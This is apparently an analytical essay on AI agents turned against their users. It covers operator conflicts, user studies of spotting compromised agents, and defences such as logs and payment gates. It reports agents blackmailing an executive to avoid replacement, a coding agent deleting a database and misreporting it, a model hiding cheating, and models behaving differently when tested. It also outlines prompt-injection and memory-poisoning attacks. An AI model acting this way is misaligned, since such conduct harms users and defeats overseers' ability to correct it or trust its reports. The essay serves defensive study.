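An agent that follows its instructions perfectly can still work against its user if the operator and the user want different things. Commercial instructions can have this effect without being dishonest. Suppose a travel site tells its assistant to recommend partner hotels where suitable. A partner charges 130 euros and pays the site 18 euros per booking, while an equally good hotel costs 110 euros and pays the site nothing. The partner hotel is suitable, so the assistant can recommend it without saying anything false, and a traveller who books it pays 20 euros more than necessary.

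The instruction leaves the assistant to decide what "suitable" means. If the site later retrains the assistant on income from bookings, El and Zou's results suggest that it may apply the word to hotels that suit the traveller less well.

Advertising creates the same conflict. A labelled advertisement beside an answer need not affect the answer, but when an advertiser pays to appear inside it, the payment changes what the assistant says. The customer can allow for this only if they know that the assistant is selling. An operator can keep advertising from influencing answers by withholding the list of advertisers from the model that writes them, and by not training that model to increase advertising income. Operators may not do this without pressure from customers or regulators, because it would reduce their income.

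When an operator and a user openly disagree, the outcome depends on the model. Menon and colleagues gave agents one goal in the operator's instructions and the opposite goal in a user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the operator every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the user. The researchers count following the operator as correct. This obedience helps a company enforce its safety rules, but it also helps enforce a hidden sales target, so a model that failed the test might serve a traveller on the booking site better.

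Agents have also acted against the people they work for when those people's plans conflicted with a goal in the agents' instructions. In Anthropic's 2025 simulations, *Agentic Misalignment*, an agent with access to an invented company's email learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to expose the affair, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one version of the test. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the agent few other ways to protect its goal, so the figure doesn't predict how often agents would do this in ordinary workplaces.

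Anthropic has since reported rates near zero for newer models. Better training probably explains part of the improvement, but the scenario is now famous, and a model may behave well because it recognises the test. Menon and colleagues found signs in some of their transcripts that agents suspected they were in an experiment. A near-zero rate on a well-known scenario is therefore weaker evidence than the same rate on a new one.

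## Whether users notice that their agent has been compromised

When an attack gets past an agent's defences, often only the user can still catch it, as with the traveller whose agent misreported a fare. Experiments suggest that most users don't notice such attacks, although the best-known figures need some correction.

### What people check after delegating a task

People may wonder whether an unexpected email from their bank is genuine, but when they have asked an agent to sort their mail, they mostly want to know whether the job is finished. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?" For example, a parent who asked an agent to summarize letters from their child's school checks that the three-line summary covers the deadlines. A compromised agent can get those right while forwarding the letters to a stranger.

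Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check its output too little. Leaving some output unchecked is reasonable, because a user who checked every email would gain little from having an agent. But attackers benefit from anything that makes users check less. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me* and found that they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the system had already done well several times.

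### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li and colleagues built a website called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), where people work with agents that the researchers have secretly compromised. They recruited 303 adults online. Almost nine in ten had a degree, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each participant did three of nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes, without knowing that the study was about security.

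The attacks reached the agent through what it read (perception), what it stored (memory) or its tools (action).

| Job | Route | What the compromised agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Perception | Spelled "University" as "Universität" |
| Choose a job candidate | Perception | Exaggerated one candidate's qualifications |
| Write a medical report | Perception | Gave a patient a falsely high depression score |
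| Assess a candidate's code | Perception | Misjudged its quality |
| Answer a question from the web | Perception | Turned off its own search tool and invented citations |
| Suggest a software library | Memory | Recommended a malicious package |
| Book a doctor's appointment and a flight | Memory | Mentioned the user's heart surgery in the flight booking |
| Answer emails | Memory | Sent personal details to the attacker and deleted the evidence |
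| Compare rides | Action | Added $10 to a rival company's fare |

The researchers then asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Both "yes" and "unsure" counted as noticing. To count as identifying the attack, a person also had to describe how it worked.

The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the attacks had succeeded against it 98.9% of the time in advance tests. The attacks also succeeded more than 93% of the time on five other models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models would probably resist many of these attacks, so real users should encounter a compromised agent far less often than the participants did. Those users would not necessarily be better at recognising one, and people may pay less attention to a danger they almost never encounter.

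### Three kinds of warning

Each participant received one of three warnings. The first was a notice at the start, like a cookie banner. The second was a small reminder beside every reply. The third was an alert that appeared when the output was suspicious and stopped the user's work until they acknowledged it. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Warning | People | Attacks noticed | Number of attacks noticed |
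|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 183 | 8.6% | 47 of 549 |
| Persistent reminder | 60 | 20.0% | 36 of 180 |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 25.0% | 45 of 180 |

With the one-time notice, people identified only 2.7% of the attacks; with the alert, they appear to have identified 17.2%. Only 24% of people confirmed that they had seen the notice.

Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it appears to be a share of attacks, because 47 out of 549 attacks gives that percentage and no whole number of people out of 183 does. Most attacks went unnoticed, but they report elsewhere that 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, noticed an attack during the session.

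The paper's group sizes are also inconsistent. The methods description gives 101, 103 and 99 people, assigned at random, but the results table gives 183, 60 and 60. An even random split would almost never be that unequal. If the researchers recruited the groups at different times, the groups may have differed in more than their warnings. If the table is right, the gap between the notice and the alert is probably too large to be chance, but the gap between the reminder and the alert could be chance. Every group got a warning, so the experiment can't show whether the notice did any good.

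The alert helped much more in some jobs than in others. It raised the share of users who noticed from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web answers, but only from 7.9% to 15% for rides and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Only about 20 people did each job with the alert, so 15% is three people. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking, which is plausible. Users can spot "Universität" just by reading an English letter, but they have to look up the real fare to notice a $10 overcharge.

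### Whether experts do worse

Among participants given the one-time notice, IT professionals noticed 6.8% of attacks (14 of 207), compared with 9.6% (33 of 342) for everyone else. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of the agent's work but trust the process behind it. But the professionals would have matched everyone else's rate by noticing about six more attacks. They also did slightly worse with the other two warnings, but even with all three groups combined, the difference could easily be chance.

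The result for education is stronger. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, while people with less education noticed 10.7%. However, education was one of ten factors the researchers tested, and the test seems to treat the three attacks each person faced as if three different people had faced them.

Dissanayake and colleagues found the opposite pattern for skill in a controlled experiment with 36 people who could program in Python. A coding agent sometimes gave them a function with a hidden defect that passed the visible checks, which participants knew covered only basic functionality. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. Beginners succeeded 17% of the time, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. No attacker was involved, but much like HAT-Lab's participants, these programmers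 saw a plausible result and no sign of trouble. Expertise probably helps when it is directly relevant to the problem.

People were usually confident in the code even when they missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 missed cases with a rating, they scored their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who fixed the defect spent almost twice as long on the task as those who did not, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8.

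### Why people miss attacks

HAT-Lab's participants rated the attack on the medical report as the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. Li and colleagues call this an "Awareness-Action Gap", meaning that people know a task is risky but don't act more safely. However, their sample questionnaire tells participants about the manipulation just before asking how severe it is, so the high rating doesn't show that they were aware of the danger while working.

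From participants' comments, Li and colleagues identify six habits of thought that let attacks through:

- **Task-focused tunnelling:** concentrating so hard on the job that warnings go unseen.
- **Partial verification:** checking the first few results and trusting the rest.
- **Utility override:** accepting a known risk because the agent is so useful.
- **Transparency preference:** taking a warning as a sign that the system is well run.
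- **Algorithmic adherence:** assuming that an agent that performs well must also be safe.
- **Vigilance degradation:** checking less after each good experience.

They also argue that these habits reinforce one another, starting with the agent's usefulness and ending with complete trust. Quotations from a single 40-minute session can illustrate such a sequence but can't establish it. The programming experiment offers some behavioural evidence on vigilance. When a hidden defect came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, people fixed 12 of 24. When one trouble-free task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the vigilance prompted by a visible failure may fade very quickly.

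Transparency preference is the most awkward of the six for designers. Participants who saw reminders or alerts and still missed the attacks often trusted AI more afterwards. One said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety". A warning that doesn't help users notice an attack may therefore make them more vulnerable to the next one.

Li and colleagues propose training people with simulated attacks. More than 90% of the participants who had noticed an attack with the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future. But they had only just learned about the attacks, and the researchers did not test them on new ones. The programming experiment did measure behavior. People fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, though practice with the software may explain part of the gain.

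### False alarms

Every agent in HAT-Lab was compromised, so someone who answered "unsure" every time would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't show whether the alert made people better at recognising attacks or just more suspicious of everything. No one appears to have repeated it with some uncompromised agents included.

The closest substitute for direct evidence is *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), which asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. Half the requests were harmless. In a typical unsafe one, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but planted text has led it to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file, "report.csv", to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history shows what is wrong.

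| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The last version quoted the user's restriction, briefly stated what the agent had put in the file and where it was about to send it, and linked to the evidence. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the further gain from organising it could be due to chance.

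People using the best version caught far more unsafe requests and refused slightly more harmless ones. But in real use, far fewer than half of requests will be attacks. If one in 1,000 were unsafe, people who kept refusing harmless requests at the same rates would refuse about 142 of the other 999 with the best version and 83 with the short description. Most users would soon stop reading the requests and approve everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found 80 in which the user had let the agent act without asking permission. Some of these users had faced hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that a long record of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than trust.

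Letting people set rules for an agent in advance should reduce the number of permission prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who could set rules such as "never delete" or "ask before spending" chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Their rate of blocking unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who had to approve every action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through under the rules, people had approved 133 when asked. Asking for permission didn't hold the agent to its task, though some people may have been happy with the extra help.

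### Friendly wrong answers

An agent's tone can also affect whether people check it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask a question of what they believed was a new health assistant. The assistant always gave false information, in either a plain or a chatty style. One false claim was that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State's account of the experiment).

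People trusted the conversational version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to conversation suppressing a mental shortcut, the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements. Participants were also given either no way to verify the answer, a small warning icon, a button they could click to check it, or a button they had to click before continuing. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and nearly half of those with the optional button did so. People who choose to click may already be more sceptical, so the compulsory button is the better test of whether checking reduces trust.

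The assistant was always wrong, so any drop in trust was an improvement. As with HAT-Lab, the experiment doesn't show whether the tool would also have made people doubt a correct answer.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three wrongly, so participants could err by trusting a wrong answer or doubting a correct one. They were free to look anything up. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, whereas a warm style had made no difference in Cheng and colleagues' work on quarrels. Whether someone checked depended more on the person than on the answer, since some participants always checked and others never did. Consulting another AI tool predicted better accuracy, but ordinary web searching did not. An optional button for checking answers will therefore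 mostly help users who were already inclined to check.

### What a useful warning needs

A warning has the best chance of working if it appears just before the user acts and includes a fact they can check in a few seconds. "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every reply, so it gives a traveller no reason to doubt a particular fare. "Your assistant reported 120 euros, but the airline's page shows 80" would give them a specific discrepancy to check. The facts must also come from a record that the agent can't alter. If a compromised agent writes its own approval request, it can claim to be sharing a summary of the invoices when it is sharing the raw invoices.

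Warnings also need to be rare, or people will learn to dismiss them. The detector must therefore raise few false alarms, and designers should test both the detector and its users on ordinary tasks as well as attacks. When a fixed rule is enough to identify an unsafe action, software should block it without asking the user. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitor to block actions automatically, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. People who saw the best version of the approval request still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

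Some deception gives the app nothing specific to warn about, such as a false answer when the traveller asks which of two hotels is quieter. The app could show the reviews that the agent read, but the traveller would then have to read them, which they had hoped to avoid.

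## The argument that the line between assistant and adversary is blurred

A traveller who can't tell whether an agent's hotel advice was honest still has to decide how far to trust it next time. Many security specialists think this shouldn't be a single decision, because a helpful agent and a harmful one are so hard to tell apart. The argument has four premises:

- The access and skill that make an agent useful also enable it to do harm.
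- Whose interests an agent serves depends on what it reads and how it was trained.
- An agent can change in steps too small to raise alarm.
- The user sees much the same output whether or not the agent is still working for them.

The conclusion is that people should trust an agent to take particular actions under particular conditions, and not trust the agent as such.

Li and colleagues, who ran the HAT-Lab experiment, call a compromised agent a "trusted inside threat" because it bypasses the defences people keep up against outsiders. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in guidance written with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that a compromised agent can leak data or disable defences while seeming to work normally.

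Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, applies the idea to intelligence agencies. She argues that agencies should watch an AI system as they watch their own officers once the system is hard to inspect and has trusted access, some discretion and influence over what the agency believes. She treats a model that only gets a fact wrong as an ordinary accuracy problem.

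The software security foundation OWASP (2025) worked with more than 100 specialists to list the ten most serious risks from agents. The ninth is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", which *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes as confident, polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. In an example from *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), an assistant tells a finance worker that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. But a poisoned memory has corrupted the check, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment.

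OWASP's list has separate entries for hijacked goals, poisoned memories and "rogue agents" that depart from their purpose. OWASP evidently thinks specialists can tell these failures apart, even if the finance worker can't.

### Hidden lines and vague lines

The line between assistant and adversary can be blurred because it is vague or because it is hidden. It is vague if no fact settles which side a case falls on, just as no exact number of grains makes a heap. It is hidden if there is such a fact but the observer can't see it. In most compromises, the line is hidden. In the earlier flight example, the agent found a fare of 80 euros and reported 120. It was working against the traveller at that moment, even though the traveller had no idea.

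The argument seems stronger when an agent changes gradually. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes an attacker who adds small sub-goals to an agent's plans until the agent no longer pursues its original aim, though each step still looks logical. In another scenario, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule until a travel-booking agent stores in its memory that chartered flights are free. But the company clearly loses money on the first free flight, however slowly the memory changed.

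The line is vague in some cases. The travel site in an earlier example told its assistant to recommend partner hotels "where suitable", and retraining on booking income could make the assistant interpret that phrase a little more loosely each month. Nobody could tell from the records when it stopped serving the traveller, because no one had decided how much worse a partner's hotel was allowed to be.

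The traveller overpays either way, but the remedies differ. Better records can reveal the line if it is hidden, but if it is vague, someone has to decide where to draw it. For example, the site could rule that a partner hotel may cost at most 5% more than the cheapest hotel with the same rating. Software could then check whether the assistant had broken the rule.

Small steps are also easiest to miss when people compare each result only with the previous one. Suppose the assistant recommends partner hotels in 20% of its answers, and the share rises by half a percentage point a week. An alarm for weekly changes of more than two points would never go off, although the share would reach 46% after a year. If the alarm instead compared each week's share with the original 20%, it would go off in the fifth week. Someone would then have to find out whether the assistant had changed or the partner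 hotels had improved.

The premise that change can happen in small steps is therefore true, but it doesn't show that alarms must fail or that gradual change is common. Some newer models barely drifted in the short tests described earlier.

### What an ordinary result tells the user

Bayes' rule shows how little a user learns from output that looks normal. Suppose outsiders have compromised 1% of mail agents. A loyal agent, meaning one that still works for its user, always produces a neat summary of the day's mail. A compromised agent does so 95% of the time. After receiving a neat summary, the user can calculate the chance that their agent is compromised:

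(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.0095

Among 10,000 such agents, 9,900 loyal ones and 95 compromised ones produce a neat summary. The user's agent is one of these 9,995, so the chance that it is compromised is about 0.95%, barely below the original 1%. The risk is low only because it was already low before the agent did anything.

The summaries probably aren't independent tests. If they were, about 45 good ones in a row would bring the chance down to 0.1%. But a hidden instruction to misreport one airline's fares wouldn't affect the mail summaries, so even a thousand good ones wouldn't be evidence that the agent reports fares accurately.

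The calculation depends on the assumed rates. With these figures, a messy summary would prove that the agent was compromised, because loyal agents never produce one. But real agents make innocent mistakes. If loyal agents also produced a messy summary 5% of the time, the user could not judge from a summary's neatness whether the agent was compromised.

Evidence that a compromise is likely to change is much more useful. Suppose software compares what the agent reported with a separate record of what it did, and the two match for 99% of loyal agents but only 20% of compromised ones. Starting from the same 1%, the possible results are:

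| Evidence | Loyal agents | Compromised agents | Chance of compromise afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary looks neat | 100% | 95% | 0.95% |
| The report matches the record | 99% | 20% | 0.2% |
| The report does not match the record | 1% | 80% | 45% |

Even after a mismatch, the agent is slightly more likely to be loyal than compromised, so the mismatch is only a reason to investigate.

The premise that output looks the same either way is therefore strongest when users check only whether the job seems finished, as many of HAT-Lab's participants probably did. It is weaker when the output contains an obvious error.

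### What the records can show

A user may see only an agent's summary, but the agent's software can log every message it opened and every tool it used. If the mail agent forwarded a school's letters to a stranger, the mail server's log would include the forwarded message even if the summary didn't mention it.

Logs can also be misleading. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. A criminal takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The log attributes each action to the trusted agent, so the entries look legitimate and the company takes longer to discover the fraud. In another of their scenarios, a malicious employee asks an agent that installs security updates to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and the agent deletes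 them because its permissions allow it to.

OWASP recommends cryptographically signed logs that nobody can alter. These would stop the employee from erasing the evidence, but they wouldn't expose the purchasing fraud, because a correctly signed entry can still record a payment that nobody was entitled to. To detect the fraud, the company also needs to know whose request led to the payment, and the model may be wrong about this. Software can at least record what the agent read just before it acted, so that a payment to a new account right after a stranger's email would stand out.

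Records help less when the agent's job is to make judgements. Graves imagines an intelligence analyst reading a well-written morning brief by an agent that has already chosen which reports to include and which to treat as unimportant. A log might show that the agent opened a report and left it out, but not whether it had a good reason. In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director said that AI "co-workers" would help the agency's analysts draft key judgements within a couple of years.

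Even an agent that nobody has tampered with could frame a brief badly. Graves recounts a similar mistake before the 1973 war, when Israeli intelligence discounted reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations because it assumed that Egypt would not attack without air superiority.

Researchers are also beginning to examine models' internal activity. Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders method translates some of this activity into ordinary language. Graves reports that in one case it showed Claude Mythos Preview considering how to avoid detection while cheating on a training task, which people who checked only the model's visible answers might have missed. Because a company that rents a model usually can't examine its internal activity, the method is for now more useful to developers than to most operators or users.

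### Limiting what an agent can do

The premise that the access that makes an agent useful also makes it dangerous is only partly true, because many agents have access they don't need. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of a calendar assistant that can open everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. Removing the extra access would make the assistant safer without making it less useful.

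Software outside the model can also check each payment against a list of approved accounts, as ScopeGate does. Mellafe Zuvic points out that such a check doesn't depend on why the model proposed a bad payment. It blocks the payment whether the cause is a planted email or a backdoor, which is a hidden response that someone trained into the model. This is a strong reply to the blurred-line argument, because the operator can protect the money without knowing whether the agent is acting as an assistant or an adversary.

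The protection depends on the list of approved suppliers being correct. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the rules may come from a model's output, even when the operator first writes them. If a company asks its agent to draft the list, a planted email could get a thief's account onto it. If the finance worker in Sotiropoulos's example can add suppliers to the list, the agent's false assurance could also defeat the gate by persuading the worker to add the thief's account.

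Separate permissions can also cause harm when combined. OWASP gives the example of an agent that retrieves confidential data with one tool and then includes it in an answer that the wrong person can see, though each step may be within the rules. A company can block some of these combinations, but an agent that summarises mail has to read the mail, and one that gives advice has to be free to choose its words. Some of the access that makes an agent useful will therefore always carry risk.

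### Whether a hijacked agent is an adversary

A hijacked agent can harm its user without wanting anything, whereas an adversary normally wants its opponent to lose. Li and colleagues describe the agent as the attack's first victim, which the attacker then uses as a weapon against the user. On this view, the blurred-line argument mistakes the attacker's weapon for an adversary.

That is a good reason not to blame the agent, but it doesn't make the user any safer. The outsider behind a hijacked agent may be intelligent and persistent, like the researcher who reworded the shared rulebook each time Ash refused to follow it. A defence has to allow for an opponent who adapts, even if the agent has no hostile aims.

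The comparison with a stolen car also fails when an agent causes harm without an outside attacker directing it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Sotiropoulos's example of a rogue agent is the software company Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion.

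Such conduct doesn't require hostility either. In Anthropic's simulation, described earlier, Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. According to Graves, Anthropic's most recent explanation is that the model had learned from stories in which an AI resists being shut down. It may have been continuing a familiar plot. If so, calling it an adversary implies a lasting ill will that it didn't have, and calling it a tool implies that someone was directing it. Saying that the agent behaved adversarially is more accurate, because it describes the effect on other people without assuming a motive.

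### The comparison with human employees

A bookkeeper has access to the company's money, could take a bribe or slide gradually into fraud, and may hand in tidy accounts throughout. If such facts blur the line between assistant and adversary for AI agents, they seem to blur it for bookkeepers too, and the argument would not be specific to AI.

Graves uses two spies to show how close the comparison is. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow for more than two decades while working for the FBI, including in counterintelligence. Routine monitoring didn't catch him, and the FBI identified him only after it obtained evidence from a Russian source. Aldrich Ames passed the CIA's polygraph tests while living far beyond his known income. Graves concludes that trusted people who understand how an institution checks them can shape what the checks find.

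Most employers respond to this risk without treating every employee as a suspect. They may require a second signature on large payments, restrict access to files and vet people in sensitive jobs more than once. The comparison with employees weakens the claim that agents are uniquely ambiguous, but it supports the conclusion that trust in an agent should depend on the action, as it already does for employees.

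The comparison with people is imperfect, and some of the differences make agents riskier. An agent has no debts or expensive house, so investigators can't look for the signs that Ames gave. An honest bookkeeper won't start working for a thief because of a sentence hidden in an invoice, but an agent might. If a company runs 1,000 copies of the same agent, that sentence could affect every copy that reads it, whereas a thief would have to corrupt 1,000 bookkeepers one by one.

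But a company can test an agent in ways the FBI couldn't test Hanssen. It can pause the agent, copy it and show the copies a suspicious invoice hundreds of times, changing one detail each time. The tests might still miss something, because agents sometimes behave differently when they are being evaluated.

Graves recommends rechecking a model throughout its use, for example when its training changes or developers discover a new kind of failure. Operators should also recheck a commercial agent when they give it a new tool or source of text, because either could suddenly change the agent's behaviour even if the model stayed the same.

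### Trusting actions instead of agents

The line between assistant and adversary is blurred for users, who usually can't tell from normal-looking output whether an agent is still working for them. An agent's good record on one job may also be little evidence of how it will behave on another. The stronger claim, that there is no real difference between an assistant and an adversary, is false, as the altered fare shows.

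That is enough to support the conclusion about trust, because the damage from being wrong varies so much between actions. In the mail example, the chance of compromise was 0.95%. If a compromised agent would spoil a newsletter summary and waste one euro's worth of the user's time, the expected loss is about one cent. If it would divert a payment of 20,000 euros, the expected loss is 190 euros. A five-minute phone call to confirm the account is therefore worthwhile for the payment, but a five-minute check of the newsletter summary is not, even though the agent is equally likely to be compromised in both cases.

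The chance also depends partly on what the agent reads. An agent that reads only its company's price list gives outsiders fewer opportunities to manipulate it than one that opens mail from strangers. A user might reasonably let an agent pay a fixed list of suppliers but not let it add a supplier after reading an email.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners are stricter and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This rule is easy to understand, but it would exclude much of the financial and medical work people want agents for. It could also fail to prevent small losses that add up, such as the overcharging on flights.

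If users decide whether to trust an agent action by action, someone has to set the conditions. Constant requests for approval would wear users out, so the operator has to build most of the conditions into the software. This is easier for payments than for advice, but a user who wants advice on hotels can still ask whether a hotel pays the operator, and can get a second opinion when the choice matters.

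### Who is responsible when an agent is turned

When an outsider turns an agent against its user, the outsider is most to blame, but victims may never find out who it was. The operator is responsible for how much damage the agent could do, because it chose the agent's access and tools. Mellafe Zuvic notes that the toolkits he examined leave the company using them responsible for checking each call, so the company can't excuse an unauthorised payment by saying the toolkit allowed it. The developer is partly responsible for how readily the model follows planted text, although no developer can yet promise that it never will.

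Users usually deserve less blame, even when they approved the harmful action. The finance worker in Sotiropoulos's example relied on a check that the company's own assistant claimed to have completed. An operator shouldn't make the user's approval its main safeguard and then blame the user when that safeguard fails. Users deserve more blame if they ignored a specific warning or switched off a protection.

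If no outsider was involved, the operator and the developer have nobody else to blame. They also can't easily claim the problem was unforeseeable, because OWASP's list of threats already includes agents that develop harmful strategies without malicious input.

Graves argues that an institution's duty to inspect a system grows as inspection becomes easier. An agency that could have examined its agent and chose not to will find that choice hard to defend. When a small business rents a model, the developer has to take on most of the duty to examine the model's internal activity, but the business can still keep logs and read them.

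Fixing the agent doesn't end the operator's responsibility. Graves points out that a developer can patch a model but can't recall an intelligence estimate that the model helped to write. The agency has to work out which judgements the agent influenced and who acted on them. Similarly, a booking company that removes the dishonest vendor's tool will stop the overcharging, but its earlier customers will still believe that they saved 25 euros. The company can use its records to identify those customers and tell them what happened, and most of them would never find out otherwise.
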